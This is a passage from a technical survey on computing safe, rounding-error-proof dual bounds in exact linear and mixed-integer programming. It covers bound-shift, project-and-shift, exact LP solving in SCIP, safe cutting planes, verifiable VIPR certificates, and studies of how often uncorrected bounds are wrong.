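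Keil, who implemented the method in the program Lurupa, describes how to find the intervals. There are usually more multipliers than free variables. Lurupa fixes the surplus multipliers at the solver's values, which leaves as many equations as unknowns, and uses an interval method to enclose the exact solution of that system. It then checks the signs, and if a reduced cost may have the wrong sign, it changes the costs by a larger amount and solves the linear program again. If the altered linear program has no solution, Lurupa tries a smaller change.

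For some programs, even a tiny change to the multipliers or the costs can rule out a finite bound. One example is minimising x₁ − x₂ subject to x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, with both variables nonnegative and unbounded above. The optimum is 0, and the multiplier 1 proves it. A multiplier of 1.001 leaves a reduced cost of −0.001 on x₁, and 0.999 leaves one of −0.001 on x₂, so any error gives a bound of minus infinity. Lowering both costs, even slightly, doesn't help, because the altered program has no finite optimum.

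Keil makes this precise with the distance to dual infeasibility, the size of the smallest change to the problem data that leaves the dual program with no feasible point. He proves that if this distance is positive and the computations are accurate enough, Jansson's method succeeds at the first attempt. The distance is positive exactly when the equations of the free variables are linearly independent and some dual solution has strictly positive multipliers on all inequalities and finite variable bounds. The program with x₁ − x₂ violates the second condition because its only dual solution has zero multipliers on both variable bounds.

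The method can also help when variable bounds are finite but huge. With upper bounds of a million, bound-shift gave −398.9998 in the example. Jansson suggests treating such bounds as infinite, which means solving another linear program but may give a much tighter result.

### Results on the netlib problems

Keil and Jansson ran the method on 87 netlib programs, using the free solver lp_solve with its default settings. They obtained a finite lower bound for 76 of them. Most of these bounds were tight. Keil gives a median relative error of 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, which is close to what one can expect from a solver that stops at a tolerance of 10⁻⁹. The worst bound, for a program called TUFF, was 0.287, compared with an optimum of about 0.292.

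For 65 programs, one altered linear program was enough. Computing the lower bound took a median of half the time needed to solve the original program. But a few programs were much harder. QAP8, for example, needed ten attempts and took about 22 times as long as the original solve.

All 11 failures were among the 21 programs for which Ordóñez and Freund had computed a distance to dual infeasibility of zero. The method found bounds for the other ten. Keil and Jansson suspect that the distances for those ten are not zero, because Ordóñez and Freund computed them without controlling rounding errors. In ten of the 11 failures, the method reached its limit of 31 attempts, which took between 0.8 and 3.9 times as long as solving the original program. On the remaining program, PILOT87, Lurupa ran for 675 times as long as the original solve without finding a bound.

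The tightness of the bound depends heavily on the quality of the solver. With an older version of lp_solve, a program with an optimum of −70 had a valid lower bound of about −737. For another program, with an optimum near −52, the bound was about −2 × 10¹³, which is also valid but useless.

Keil and Jansson also let every coefficient vary by one part in a million in either direction. The resulting lower bounds hold for every linear program in that range, and most were within a relative error of about 10⁻⁴ of the original optimum.

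### Project-and-shift

Jansson's method solves at least one additional linear program for nearly every bound, so the extra time accumulates in a search tree with thousands of subproblems. Branching changes the variable bounds, and the solver sometimes adds constraints, but the original constraint matrix stays the same across subproblems. Steffy and Wolter's project-and-shift method can therefore do the slow computations once, before the search begins, and reuse the results at every subproblem.

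The method treats each finite variable bound as an ordinary constraint, so A and b include a row for each bound, and y includes a multiplier for each of these rows. A dual solution is feasible if Aᵀy = c and no entry of y is negative.

The setup phase has three steps, all in exact rational arithmetic:

1. Choose a set S of constraints whose multipliers can correct any error in the dual equations. In the language of linear algebra, the columns of Aᵀ that belong to S must span the whole space.
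2. Factorise that part of Aᵀ into triangular matrices, which makes it quick to solve equations with it later.
3. Find an exactly feasible dual point y\* whose entries in S are all strictly positive. This takes one or two exact linear programs.

At each subproblem, the floating-point solver supplies an approximate y. The method sets any negative entries to zero and then computes the dual residual c − Aᵀy exactly. The projection step uses the stored factors to find a correction w that changes only multipliers in S and satisfies Aᵀw = c − Aᵀy. The point y + w satisfies the dual equations exactly, but some of its entries may be negative.

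The shift repairs the signs by moving toward y\*. The method takes the smallest λ between 0 and 1 for which

(1 − λ)(y + w) + λy\*

has no negative entries. Every point on the line between y + w and y\* satisfies the equations, because both ends do. Only entries in S can be negative, and y\* is positive there, so a suitable λ always exists. The new point is exactly feasible, and weak duality turns it into a safe bound. If the solver has added constraints since the start, y\* gets zeros for their multipliers and stays feasible.

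In the example without upper bounds, the four multipliers belong to the two constraints and to x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0. The solver's approximate solution is (0.2501, 0.25, 0, 0), with residuals −0.0003 and −0.0001. If S contains the two variable bounds, the projection gives (0.2501, 0.25, −0.0003, −0.0001). For y\* we can use (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), which is feasible and has a dual value of 0.8. A shift of λ ≈ 0.0015 makes the third entry zero and gives a safe bound of about 0.9999, whereas bound-shift gave minus infinity.

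If S contains the two original constraints instead, the projection gives (0.25, 0.25, 0, 0). This is the exact dual optimum, so no shift is needed and the bound is 1.

### What governs the loss

Let v be the dual value of the approximate solution and v\* that of y\*. Let d be the smallest entry of y\* in S, and let m be the size of the most negative entry of w (or zero if there is none). Provided that v is at least v\*, Steffy and Wolter's formula, rewritten for minimisation, guarantees a bound of at least

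v − (m/d)(v − v\*) − max(−b·w, 0).

A good y\* therefore has a high dual value and no tiny entries in S. In the example, with S containing the variable bounds, the point (0, 0.33, 0.67, 0.01) is also feasible, but its entry of 0.01 forces the method to shift further, and the bound drops to about 0.9968.

These two aims can conflict. Steffy and Wolter first tried to achieve both with a single linear program. With a weight of 0.1 on the dual value, the program returned an unusable point, with a zero entry in S, for 17 of the 59 problems. With a weight of 0.0001, it still did so for two. They then compared more reliable choices, including maximising the smallest entry alone, and maximising the smallest entry first and then the dual value.

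For S, they compared using all the constraints with using only the active ones, which hold with equality at the optimum of the first relaxation. The counts below show how many of the 59 problems had a given relative loss at that relaxation.

| Constraints in S | Choice of y\* | No loss | Up to 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ | Above 10⁻³ | No bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Largest minimum entry | 19 | 32 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
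| Active | Minimum entry, then dual value | 18 | 37 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All | Largest minimum entry | 12 | 38 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| All | Minimum entry, then dual value | 12 | 40 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Active constraints work better, as they did in the example. Changing the multiplier of a loose variable bound can weaken the dual bound a lot, because a large variable bound gives the multiplier a large coefficient in the dual value.

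The method works if the dual equations are linearly independent and no multiplier is zero in every dual solution. This amounts to Keil's condition of a positive distance to dual infeasibility. The condition always holds when all variables have finite bounds and the dual program is feasible. Of the 59 problems, 28 had finite bounds on all variables and 57 met the condition. The netlib results were worse, with a computed distance of zero for 21 of 87 programs, so the success rate depends heavily on where the problems come from.

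### Project-and-shift in a search tree

Project-and-shift isn't worth using for a single linear program. At the first relaxation, the fastest variant took 2.7 seconds on average (geometric mean, here and below), while solving the program exactly took 1.3 seconds. The method recovers its setup time only if the search goes on for long enough.

Steffy and Wolter tested six variants for computing safe bounds and an exact linear programming solver in an exact version of SCIP, with a limit of 24 hours per problem. On the 49 problems that every setting solved, the fastest variant took 453 seconds and exact linear programming took 846. They needed almost the same number of subproblems, 19,345 and 19,169 respectively, so the slightly weaker bounds rarely caused additional branching. Computing safe bounds took roughly 16 milliseconds per subproblem, compared with 35 for exact solving.

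Results on individual problems differed widely from the averages. On markshare4_0, which has nearly four million subproblems, project-and-shift took 26 minutes and exact linear programming took more than six hours. But on another problem, exact linear programming finished in 77 seconds after 190 subproblems, while all six variants of project-and-shift were still running after 24 hours and more than 250,000 subproblems. Exact linear programming also solved 52 problems, two more than any variant of project-and-shift.

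Bound-shift is much faster than project-and-shift or exact solving when it applies. On 24 problems with finite bounds on all variables, it took 77 seconds on average, compared with 385 for project-and-shift and 510 for exact solving. SCIP without any safe bounds took 58 seconds.

Infeasible subproblems need separate treatment because they have no optimal dual solution to repair. One option is to correct the solver's approximate Farkas vector in a similar way, but this requires a stronger condition, which held for only 48 of the 59 problems. The other is to repair a dual solution whose objective value is higher than that of the best known solution, which is enough to discard the subproblem. This second option was about 4% faster in the tests, but it works only if the solver has a solution or some other upper bound on the optimal value.

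### Programs whose dual has no interior

Project-and-shift cannot start on the program with x₁ − x₂ because it needs a strictly positive y\*, and the multipliers on both variable bounds must be zero. Ernst Althaus and Daniel Dumitriu's algorithm handles this case by first detecting which inequalities can hold only with equality. It fixes those at equality and moves the approximate solution away from the boundaries of the remaining ones. In the example, it would fix the two multipliers at zero, and the equations would then give a multiplier of exactly 1 on the constraint and a safe bound of 0.

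Dumitriu and Althaus use this approach in *Fast and Accurate Bounds on Linear Programs* to certify that a program is feasible, and report a much higher success rate than earlier methods. They extend it to safe bounds on the objective in *Certifying feasibility and objective value of linear programs*, using rational arithmetic as little as possible. Steffy and Wolter point out that the algorithm has to solve an auxiliary problem for every bound, and that numerical problems can still make it fail.

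### Solving the linear program exactly

If no correction gives a useful bound, the solver can use exact linear programming instead. This gives the tightest bound the relaxation allows and does not require finite variable bounds or an interior dual point.

Exact solvers rely on the fact that a floating-point solver may find the right basis even when its solution is slightly wrong. A basis specifies which constraints hold with equality at a corner of the feasible region. In the example, both original constraints do. The equations 3x₁ + x₂ = 2 and x₁ + 3x₂ = 2 give x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, and 3y₁ + y₂ = 1 and y₁ + 3y₂ = 1 give multipliers of exactly 0.25. An exact solver takes the basis from a floating-point run, solves both systems in exact fractions, and checks whether the results are feasible. If they are, this proves that they are optimal.

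Solving an LP exactly is slow because it requires arithmetic on fractions. Adding 1/7 and 1/11 gives 18/77, and after thousands of such steps the numerators and denominators can have very many digits. Eifler, Nicolas-Thouvenin and Gleixner (2023), in *Combining Precision Boosting with LP Iterative Refinement for Exact Linear Optimization*, note that factorising the basis matrix exactly can be a major bottleneck. Project-and-shift factorises a matrix exactly only once, whereas an exact solver may have to do so at every subproblem in a search tree, because the basis can change each time.

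If the first basis is wrong, even more computation is needed. One remedy is precision boosting, as in the solver QSopt_ex. It solves the program again with 128-bit numbers, then 192, then 288, and so on, with tighter tolerances each time, until the basis passes the exact check. This is robust, but simplex steps at high precision are slow.

The alternative, iterative refinement, keeps the simplex steps in double precision. It computes the errors of the current solution exactly, scales them up, and solves a new linear program with the same matrix and the scaled errors as its data. In the example, multiplying the dual residuals −0.0003 and −0.0001 by 10,000 gives −3 and −1. The solver finds a correction of −1 to the first multiplier. Dividing this correction by 10,000 and adding it to the multiplier changes 0.2501 to 0.25. Each round adds more correct digits but requires solving another linear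 program and doing more rational arithmetic.

Refinement fails if the floating-point solver has a serious failure, such as running into a nearly singular matrix or wrongly reporting infeasibility. Eifler and colleagues therefore start with refinement and raise the solver's precision, which is called precision boosting, only when refinement fails. They tested this on 175 linear programs for which the first floating-point basis was not optimal. Refinement alone solved 70, while boosting alone and the combination each solved 170. On the 70 that all three solved, boosting alone took about 1.5 times as long as the combination on general test problems, and twice as long on problems that had been difficult for an exact mixed-integer solver.

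Exact solving can be faster than a correction. In *A Comparison of Software Packages for Verified Linear Programming*, Keil tested Lurupa and QSopt_ex on 102 feasible real-world programs with fewer than 1,500 variables. QSopt_ex solved all of them and was usually faster, while Lurupa solved 99. Lurupa's interval library stored every zero in the matrix, which may explain part of the difference. On 27 random programs with few zeros, Lurupa solved all 27, but QSopt_ex solved only the 18 with up to 200 variables within the time limit of 100 times the fastest solver's time. The random programs had finite bounds on every variable, so Lurupa could compute their lower bounds without altering the costs.

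## What do the corrections cost inside exact mixed-integer solvers?

A mixed-integer solver needs a bound at every subproblem, so even a quick correction can take a lot of time over a whole search. A correction can also slow the search by slightly weakening the bound, which may prevent the solver from discarding a subproblem. When all variables have finite bounds, bound-shift makes the search about a third slower on average. Exact solvers are much slower than ordinary ones, partly because they lack many of the techniques that make ordinary solvers fast.

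### One search tree, two versions of the problem

*An exact rational mixed-integer programming solver* (Cook, Koch and colleagues, 2010) describes a hybrid solver. Before it, there were two main designs for exact solvers, one of which does all its arithmetic in fractions. A solver of this kind, which called QSopt_ex at every subproblem, was two or three orders of magnitude slower than commercial solvers.

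The other design uses floating-point arithmetic throughout, with directed rounding wherever an error would matter. It is much faster, but it cannot store a coefficient such as 1/3 exactly, and in general it needs finite bounds on all variables. Once branching has fixed all the integer variables, the solver cannot split the subproblem further, so if the corrected bound is too weak to discard it, the solver has to solve the relaxation exactly.

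The hybrid solver, built into SCIP, has one search tree but stores the problem twice, once in fractions and once in floating-point numbers. It handles each subproblem as follows:

1. It solves the floating-point relaxation with an ordinary LP solver.
2. If the LP solver reports that there is no feasible point, the hybrid solver checks this safely. If the relaxation turns out to be feasible, it solves it exactly.
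3. Otherwise, it computes a safe dual bound from the approximate multipliers. It discards the subproblem if this bound is at least the value of the best known solution, with no tolerance in the comparison.
4. If the subproblem is still open and the relaxation's solution is nearly whole, it solves the relaxation exactly and tests whether the solution really is whole.
5. If that does not settle the subproblem, it splits it.

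Bound-shift requires the solver to round the floating-point coefficients so that every feasible point of the exact problem stays feasible. Branching preserves this property because the new variable bounds are whole numbers, which both the exact and floating-point versions can represent exactly.

### Choosing a correction

Cook and colleagues also tested basis verification, which computes the dual solution for the floating-point solver's final basis in exact rational arithmetic and uses it if it is feasible. Unlike an exact LP solver, it doesn't look for a better basis if that solution is infeasible. Cook, Koch and colleagues (2013) point out in *A hybrid branch-and-bound approach for exact rational mixed-integer programming* that the subproblem can then still use its parent's bound.

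They compared the methods at the first relaxation of 155 problems from public collections. The table shows how many problems had each level of relative bound loss. The last column gives the average time relative to bound-shift.

| Method | No loss | Up to 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ | Above 10⁻³ | No bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound-shift | 37 | 72 | 3 | 0 | 43 | 1.0 |
| Project-and-shift | 51 | 85 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 7.1 |
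| Basis verification | 151 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Exact linear programming | 155 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

Bound-shift usually gave either a very tight bound or no finite bound. Of its 112 finite bounds, 109 were within a relative 10⁻⁹ of the optimum. The reported times understate how much faster it is, because the comparison counted any time under one second as one second.

Based on these results, the solver tries bound-shift first at each subproblem. If this gives no finite bound, it uses project-and-shift when the constraint matrix has at most 10,000 nonzero entries and basis verification when it has more. Trying bound-shift worked slightly better than using the sizes of the variable bounds to predict whether it would succeed. With a limit of one hour per problem, the solver solved 43 problems with this rule, 33 with bound-shift alone, and 35 with project-and-shift alone. Adding an exact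 solve whenever a subproblem seemed very likely to be discarded raised the total to 45.

To save work, one variant computed a safe bound only when the uncorrected bound was high enough to discard the subproblem. On the problems that no setting finished, it processed about twice as many subproblems in the hour, but it solved only 37 problems in total. Cook and colleagues don't explain the drop, but they recommend further tests.

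The next table gives average solving times on the 24 problems that every setting solved.

| Setting | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary floating-point solver | 29.1 |
| Bound-shift | 39.0 |
| Project-and-shift | 103.4 |
| Basis verification | 126.3 |
| Exact linear programming | 146.5 |
| Automatic choice | 38.9 |

Bound-shift took about a third longer than the ordinary solver, as it did in the tests by Steffy and Wolter on problems with finite bounds. Exact linear programming took five times as long as the ordinary solver, compared with nearly nine times in their tests. These averages understate the slowdown from the slow methods, since they leave out any problem that a slow method failed to finish. No setting solved another 105 problems within the hour. On these, the ordinary solver processed about 970,000 subproblems on average, compared with 476,000 for bound-shift, 88,000 for project-and-shift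 and 40,000 for exact linear programming.

The ordinary solver in both studies was a stripped-down version of SCIP that only did branch and bound. Comparing against this version isolates the overhead of safe bounds, but the version is much slower than full SCIP.

### Where the time goes

A later version of the hybrid solver spends much less time on safe bounds. In *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming*, Eifler and Gleixner (2021) replaced QSopt_ex with SoPlex, an exact LP solver based on iterative refinement, and revised how the solver chooses between corrections. They tested it on 57 problems that are easy for an ordinary solver and 50 that are numerically difficult, for example because their coefficients differ greatly in size. The table shows the average share of solving time that each method took.

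| Method | Easy, original | Easy, revised | Difficult, original | Difficult, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound-shift | 2.9% | 10.8% | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| Project-and-shift | 40.3% | 27.8% | 22.7% | 24.8% |
| Exact linear programming | 32.1% | 4.4% | 62.2% | 40.1% |

Average solving time fell from 128 to 39 seconds on the easy problems and from 237 to 47 seconds on the difficult ones. Faster exact solving made it practical to set up project-and-shift for large problems, so Eifler and Gleixner dropped the limit of 10,000 nonzero entries. Project-and-shift then replaced many slower exact solves. Bound-shift takes a larger share of the time partly because implementation details made each call slower.

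The revised solver also switches off bound-shift if its success rate falls below 20%. This helps on problems with missing or huge variable bounds, where the solver would otherwise try bound-shift at every subproblem and then have to use another method.

Another change concerns LP solvers that stop early. An ordinary mixed-integer solver gives its LP solver the value of the best known solution as a limit. The LP solver stops as soon as its dual bound passes this limit, because the subproblem can then be discarded. This leaves almost no room for a correction. For example, if the best solution has value 10 and the LP solver stops at 10.0000001, a correction of 0.000001 lowers the safe bound to 9.9999991. The subproblem then stays open, even though a few more simplex steps might have raised the bound to 12.

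Eifler and Gleixner therefore raise the limit slightly, by an amount based on the errors observed so far in the search. In this example, a limit of 10.00001 would leave enough room for the correction. If the safe bound still falls short, the solver solves the relaxation again without a limit.

### Safe cutting planes

Most of the remaining difference from ordinary solvers came from other techniques, such as cutting planes. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra constraint that removes fractional points from the relaxation but keeps every whole-number solution. Suppose x₁ and x₂ must be whole numbers with 3x₁ − 4x₂ ≤ 2 and −x₁ + 6x₂ ≤ 3. Adding a third of the first constraint to the second gives 4⅔x₂ ≤ 3⅔. This puts x₂ below 1, and since x₂ must be a whole number, the constraint x₂ ≤ 0 is a cut.

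Rounding errors can make a cut remove the best solution. Eifler and Gleixner (2023), in *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework*, prevent this with a method that Cook et al. introduced in 2009. Like bound-shift, it uses the variable bounds to compensate for errors. If directed rounding turns the coefficient 4⅔ into 5 and x₂ is known to be at most 4, the left-hand side grows by at most ⅓ × 4 = 4/3. Adding this to the right-hand side gives the valid constraint 5x₂ ≤ 5. The correction weakens the cut, which now implies only that x₂ ≤ 1, though real rounding errors are far smaller than in this example. The method needs just one finite bound on each variable in the cut, because the solver can round the coefficient up or down to suit that bound.

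Safe cuts unexpectedly slowed the exact LP solver. Their coefficients are floating-point numbers, which often become fractions with very large denominators when the solver converts them. Average time in the exact LP solver rose from 7 to 19 seconds per problem, and on some problems it took up most of the total running time. Eifler and Gleixner then replaced the coefficients with nearby fractions whose denominators are at most 2¹⁷, and used the variable bounds again to keep the cuts valid. This reduced the average to 11 seconds.

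Eifler and Gleixner tested the cuts on 132 problems from MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection, and ran each problem with three random seeds. With the simplified cuts, the solver completed 158 of the 396 runs instead of 130, and the average time fell by 26.8%. Similar cuts reduced the time of a comparable floating-point solver by 35.1%. They suspect that slightly weaker cuts matter more in an exact solver than in a floating-point one, because an exact solver has no tolerance that would let it discard a subproblem whose bound just misses the required value.

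### Learning from discarded subproblems

Solvers can also reuse the multipliers that closed a subproblem, a technique called dual proof analysis. Suppose the bound x₁ ≥ 5 in the infeasible example from the Kepler proof came from branching. The weighted constraints added up to 1.704x₁ + 0.00032x₂ ≤ 8.2176, which contradicts that bound because x₂ cannot be negative.

The combined constraint doesn't depend on the branching decision, so it is valid everywhere in the search tree. It implies that x₁ is at most about 4.82, so the solver can discard any later subproblem with x₁ ≥ 5 without solving an LP. Deriving tighter variable bounds from a single constraint is called constraint propagation. If the solver discarded a subproblem because its bound was too high, the combined constraint also includes the condition that the objective value must be no worse than the best known solution's.

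*Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis in a Numerically Exact MIP Solver* (Borst, Eifler and Gleixner, 2024) makes both techniques safe. In dual proof analysis, the multipliers can come straight from the floating-point solver, as with bound-shift. Only adding the constraints together needs directed rounding, with the same adjustment as for cuts. During propagation, the solver tracks the largest and smallest values that each constraint's left-hand side can take, and rounds them outward. An ordinary solver has to recompute these values regularly because errors accumulate, but the outward-rounded values stay valid.

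The two techniques together reduced solving time by 23.4% in the exact solver and 44.5% in a comparable floating-point solver. Propagation alone helped about equally, with reductions of 11.6% and 12.7%, so most of the difference came from learned constraints. One likely reason is that a learned constraint may fall just short of proving infeasibility. A floating-point solver can accept this within its tolerance, but an exact solver has to solve the LP. Changing a variable bound is also slower in the exact solver, which has to convert the new bound to a fraction.

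### The exact mode of SCIP 10.0

These methods became part of the regular version of SCIP in November 2025. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes an exact mode that users can turn on with one setting before loading a problem. SCIP then reads the problem data as fractions, so 0.1 is exactly one tenth. It simplifies the problem in rational arithmetic before the search and uses only components that their developers have marked as safe.

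SCIP's ordinary heuristics, which look for good solutions quickly, can still run in floating-point arithmetic. Their solutions are rarely exactly feasible, so SCIP fixes the integer variables at their rounded values and solves for the remaining variables exactly.

For dual bounds, SCIP uses bound-shift and project-and-shift, and solves the relaxation exactly if they fail. By default, it also solves it exactly in several cases where doing so is likely to save time later, including when the floating-point bound is close to the value needed to discard the node, when the solution is nearly integral, and at tree depths 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on.

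Hojny and colleagues compared SCIP's exact mode with its default version and with a reduced floating-point version that has only the features available in exact mode. They ran the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark problems with three random seeds and a two-hour limit.

| Setting | Runs solved | Mean time on the 350 runs that at least one setting solved | Mean time on the 153 runs that all settings solved |
|---|---|---|---|
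| Exact | 161 | 2,731 s | 798 s |
| Reduced floating-point | 235 | 1,059 s | 223 s |
| Default floating-point | 342 | 255 s | 118 s |

SCIP's exact mode was 2.6 to 3.6 times slower than floating-point SCIP with the same features, and about 7 to 11 times slower than the default version. The larger figure is probably too low, because the exact mode failed to finish more than half of the 350 runs, and runs that reached the two-hour limit were counted as taking only two hours.

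The corrections account for only part of this. On the 153 runs that all settings solved, the exact mode needed about 2.5 times as many subproblems as the reduced version. Hojny and colleagues give several reasons. Exactly feasible solutions are harder to find, and the search can end only when the upper and lower bounds are equal, with no tolerance. Ordinary SCIP also solves trial LPs to decide which variable to split on, and uses the results to tighten variable bounds. The exact mode doesn't make the bounds from these LPs safe, so it can use them only to choose the variable.

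Solvers for a single type of problem can sometimes use a simpler correction. *Advancing Branch-and-Price for Graph Coloring* (2026) describes a solver that colours the points of a network with as few colours as possible, giving linked points different colours. A dual solution gives each point a nonnegative weight, and the weights in any set of points with no links between them must total at most 1. The sum of all the weights is then a lower bound on the number of colours.

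The solver uses CPLEX for its LPs. It multiplies CPLEX's approximate weights by a large integer k and rounds the results to integers. It then uses integer arithmetic to search for a set of unlinked points whose rounded weights total more than k. If no such set exists, the rounded weights divided by k are exactly feasible, and their sum, rounded up to an integer, is a safe bound.

### Certificates that another program can check

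An exact solver can still return a wrong answer if its code contains a bug. SCIP can therefore write a proof of its result in the VIPR format. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) introduced this format, which is designed to be easy to check. The proof contains the problem, the solution, and a list of derived constraints, each with a reason. A constraint can be a weighted sum of earlier ones, the result of rounding to a whole number, or part of an argument by cases.

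Cheung and colleagues give a small infeasible example with two integer variables, which adds 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 1 to the two constraints in the cutting-plane example. The proof has three cases. If x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0, subtracting twice the first inequality and three times the second from 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 1 gives the contradiction 0 ≥ 1. If x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 1, another weighted sum gives the same contradiction. If x₁ ≥ 1, a weighted sum gives x₂ ≥ ¼, which rounds up to x₂ ≥ 1 because x₂ is an integer, and a further weighted sum then gives 0 ≥ 1.

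Since x₂ must be at most 0 or at least 1, the first two results together rule out x₁ ≤ 0. The same argument for x₁ then rules out every case. A branch-and-bound tree becomes a list of such steps, which the checker can verify line by line regardless of how the solver works.

A certificate must give the checker multipliers that reproduce the objective function exactly, so a safe objective value is not enough. In the earlier example with the objective x₁ + x₂ and multipliers 0.2501 and 0.25, four-digit arithmetic gave the safe bound 0.98. The calculation only showed that each reduced cost was between −0.001 and 0, which is enough to prove the bound but doesn't determine the exact multipliers for combining the constraints.

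The certificate must include the exact reduced costs, −0.0003 and −0.0001, as multipliers on the upper bounds x₁ ≤ 10 and x₂ ≤ 10. The checker can then add the four constraints to get exactly x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.9962, which also proves the weaker bound of 0.98.

Bound-shift normally returns only the safe value, so SCIP has to compute these multipliers separately when it writes a certificate. In the 2021 tests, certificates increased solving time by 101.2% on the easy problems and 51.4% on the difficult ones. The increase was larger on the easy problems because the solver used bound-shift more often there. Still, computing bounds took only about 7 of the 33 extra seconds on the easy problems. Much of the rest went into tracking the tree and writing out the multipliers. Checking a certificate took less than a second on average.

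Safe cuts need a similar repair. In the cutting-plane example, the solver records that 5x₂ ≤ 5 comes from adding a third of the first constraint to the second, but the exact sum is 4⅔x₂ ≤ 3⅔. After the search, a separate program supplies the missing ⅓x₂ by adding ⅓ times the bound x₂ ≤ 4 to the derivation. This lets the solver keep using fast floating-point arithmetic for most of this work. With cuts included, certificates increased solving time by 47.1% in the 2023 tests, or by 57.7% including the repairs and the final check.

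Certificates can also expose errors that don't affect the final answer. The original solver correctly reported that one of the difficult problems had no solution, but Eifler and Gleixner used the certificate to discover that the solver had derived this result incorrectly.

The standard checker is a C++ program that uses exact arithmetic. Hojny and colleagues also mention a checker proved correct with the proof assistant HOL4. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates*, Wood, Zhou and Wu (2023) instead turn the certificate into a logical formula that a general-purpose logic solver can check.

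However, SCIP's certificates cover only the search, not the simplification of the problem beforehand. SCIP writes a separate certificate to show that the final solution is feasible for the original problem, but an error in the simplification could remove a better solution, and the checker would not detect it. So far, SCIP can certify the simplification only for problems with whole-number data in which every variable is 0 or 1.

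## How often are uncorrected bounds wrong?

Most solvers rely on tolerances instead of correcting their bounds, and most users are happy with the results. Whether corrections are worth making depends partly on how often uncorrected bounds are wrong.

Comparing the final answers of exact and floating-point branch and bound gives a first indication of how often uncorrected bounds are wrong. Cook and colleagues ran both versions in SCIP on the 57 easy and 50 numerically difficult problems that Eifler and Gleixner later reused. On the easy problems, most of the optimal values were identical, and the 12 differences were tiny. Both versions finished 26 of the difficult problems, and their answers differed on half of these, in five cases by a significant amount.

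But a solver can discard a subproblem because of a false bound and still return the correct answer, if the subproblem contains no better solution. Hoen and Gleixner therefore rechecked every leaf of SCIP's search trees on the same two sets of problems. They know of no earlier study that did this.

### Rechecking the leaves

The easy problems come from standard libraries, and SCIP's branch and bound could solve each within two hours. Cook and colleagues picked the difficult ones from more than 600 candidates that showed signs of trouble. Some had ill-conditioned relaxations, some contained numbers that differed in size by a factor of 10¹⁰ or more, and some produced inconsistent results with different solvers or settings.

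Hoen and Gleixner set SCIP to do only branch and bound, without cutting planes or other extras. Before each run, they simplified the problem and derived some of the missing variable bounds in exact arithmetic, which helps bound-shift work more often. They ran each problem twice, the second time with the variables and constraints in a different order. The time limit was three hours for solving the problem and checking the leaves.

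Solving every leaf exactly would have been too slow, so they began with the cheapest check and used the next one only if the result was inconclusive:

1. Compute a safe bound from the solver's multipliers with bound-shift, or test its Farkas vector in the same way.
2. Round the solver's values to nearby fractions with small denominators, such as 0.33333333 to 1/3, and check these exactly.
3. Compute the exact solution for the solver's final basis. This step is not available for leaves that the LP solver reports as infeasible, because it supplies no basis for them.
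4. Solve the relaxation with an exact LP solver.

If SCIP had closed a leaf because it found a solution there, they rounded the integer variables to whole numbers and solved for the remaining variables exactly.

### Types of error

Hoen and Gleixner distinguish four ways in which SCIP can close a leaf wrongly:

- Bound error: SCIP discards the leaf because of its lower bound, but the exact optimum of the relaxation is below the value of the best known solution.
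- Infeasibility error: SCIP reports that the relaxation has no feasible point, but it has one.
- Solution error: SCIP accepts a slightly infeasible point as a solution, and no choice of the continuous variables makes it exactly feasible.
- Gap error: The accepted point can be made exactly feasible, but its objective value then no longer matches the exact lower bound of the leaf, so a better solution may remain there.

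A bound error or gap error is weak if SCIP later finds a solution that justifies closing the leaf, and strong otherwise. For example, suppose the best known solution has value 10 and SCIP closes a leaf whose exact bound is 9.9999999. If SCIP later finds a solution of value 9, that solution justifies closing the leaf, so the error is weak. A solution error is weak if the relaxation has no feasible point, since closing the leaf then loses nothing.

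Even a strong error shows only that SCIP's reason for closing the leaf was invalid, not that SCIP lost a better solution. The exact checks also give a valid lower bound for every wrongly closed leaf. The smallest of these bounds limits how far the true optimum can be below SCIP's answer.

The counts leave out some indirect damage. Hoen and Gleixner compare each bound with the best value SCIP had at the time, even if that value came from a false solution. This avoids counting the same mistake many times. But one false solution with a very low value can cause SCIP to discard many subproblems it should have searched, and these discards don't count as errors. On the network planning problem dfn6_load, they found eight solution errors and nine weak bound errors among 11,210 leaves. SCIP reported an optimum of about 3.744, but the true optimum is between 3.768 and 4.401.

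### What they found

On 55 of the 57 easy problems, SCIP made no wrong decision in either run, although it ran out of time on one of them before reaching a leaf. The exceptions were dano3_4 and vpm2. On dano3_4, one of 29 leaves had a strong gap error, and the reported optimum was too high by about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. On vpm2, the first run had 34 strong and 5 weak bound errors among 688,018 leaves, and the second had 167 strong and 11 weak ones among 649,085. Both runs still gave the correct optimum of 13.75.

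Of the 50 difficult problems, 25 in the first run and 27 in the second had no wrong decisions. SCIP reached the time limit on 14 of these in each run, so it finished with a provably exact answer on only 11 and 13 problems, respectively. The 50 problems include Neumaier's twenty-variable program, which most solvers failed to solve in 2002. Hoen and Gleixner list no errors for it.

The number of wrong decisions is a poor guide to the error in the final answer, as these examples from the first run show:

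| Problem | Leaves | Wrong decisions | SCIP's answer | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vpm2 | 688,018 | 39 | 13.75 | 13.75 |
| tkatTV5 | 8,459 | 41 | 28,117,644.225 | 28,117,644.225 |
| aim-200 | 7,414 | 1 | infeasible | 200 |
| alu10_7 | 811 | 1 | 83 | infeasible |
| ns1866531 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

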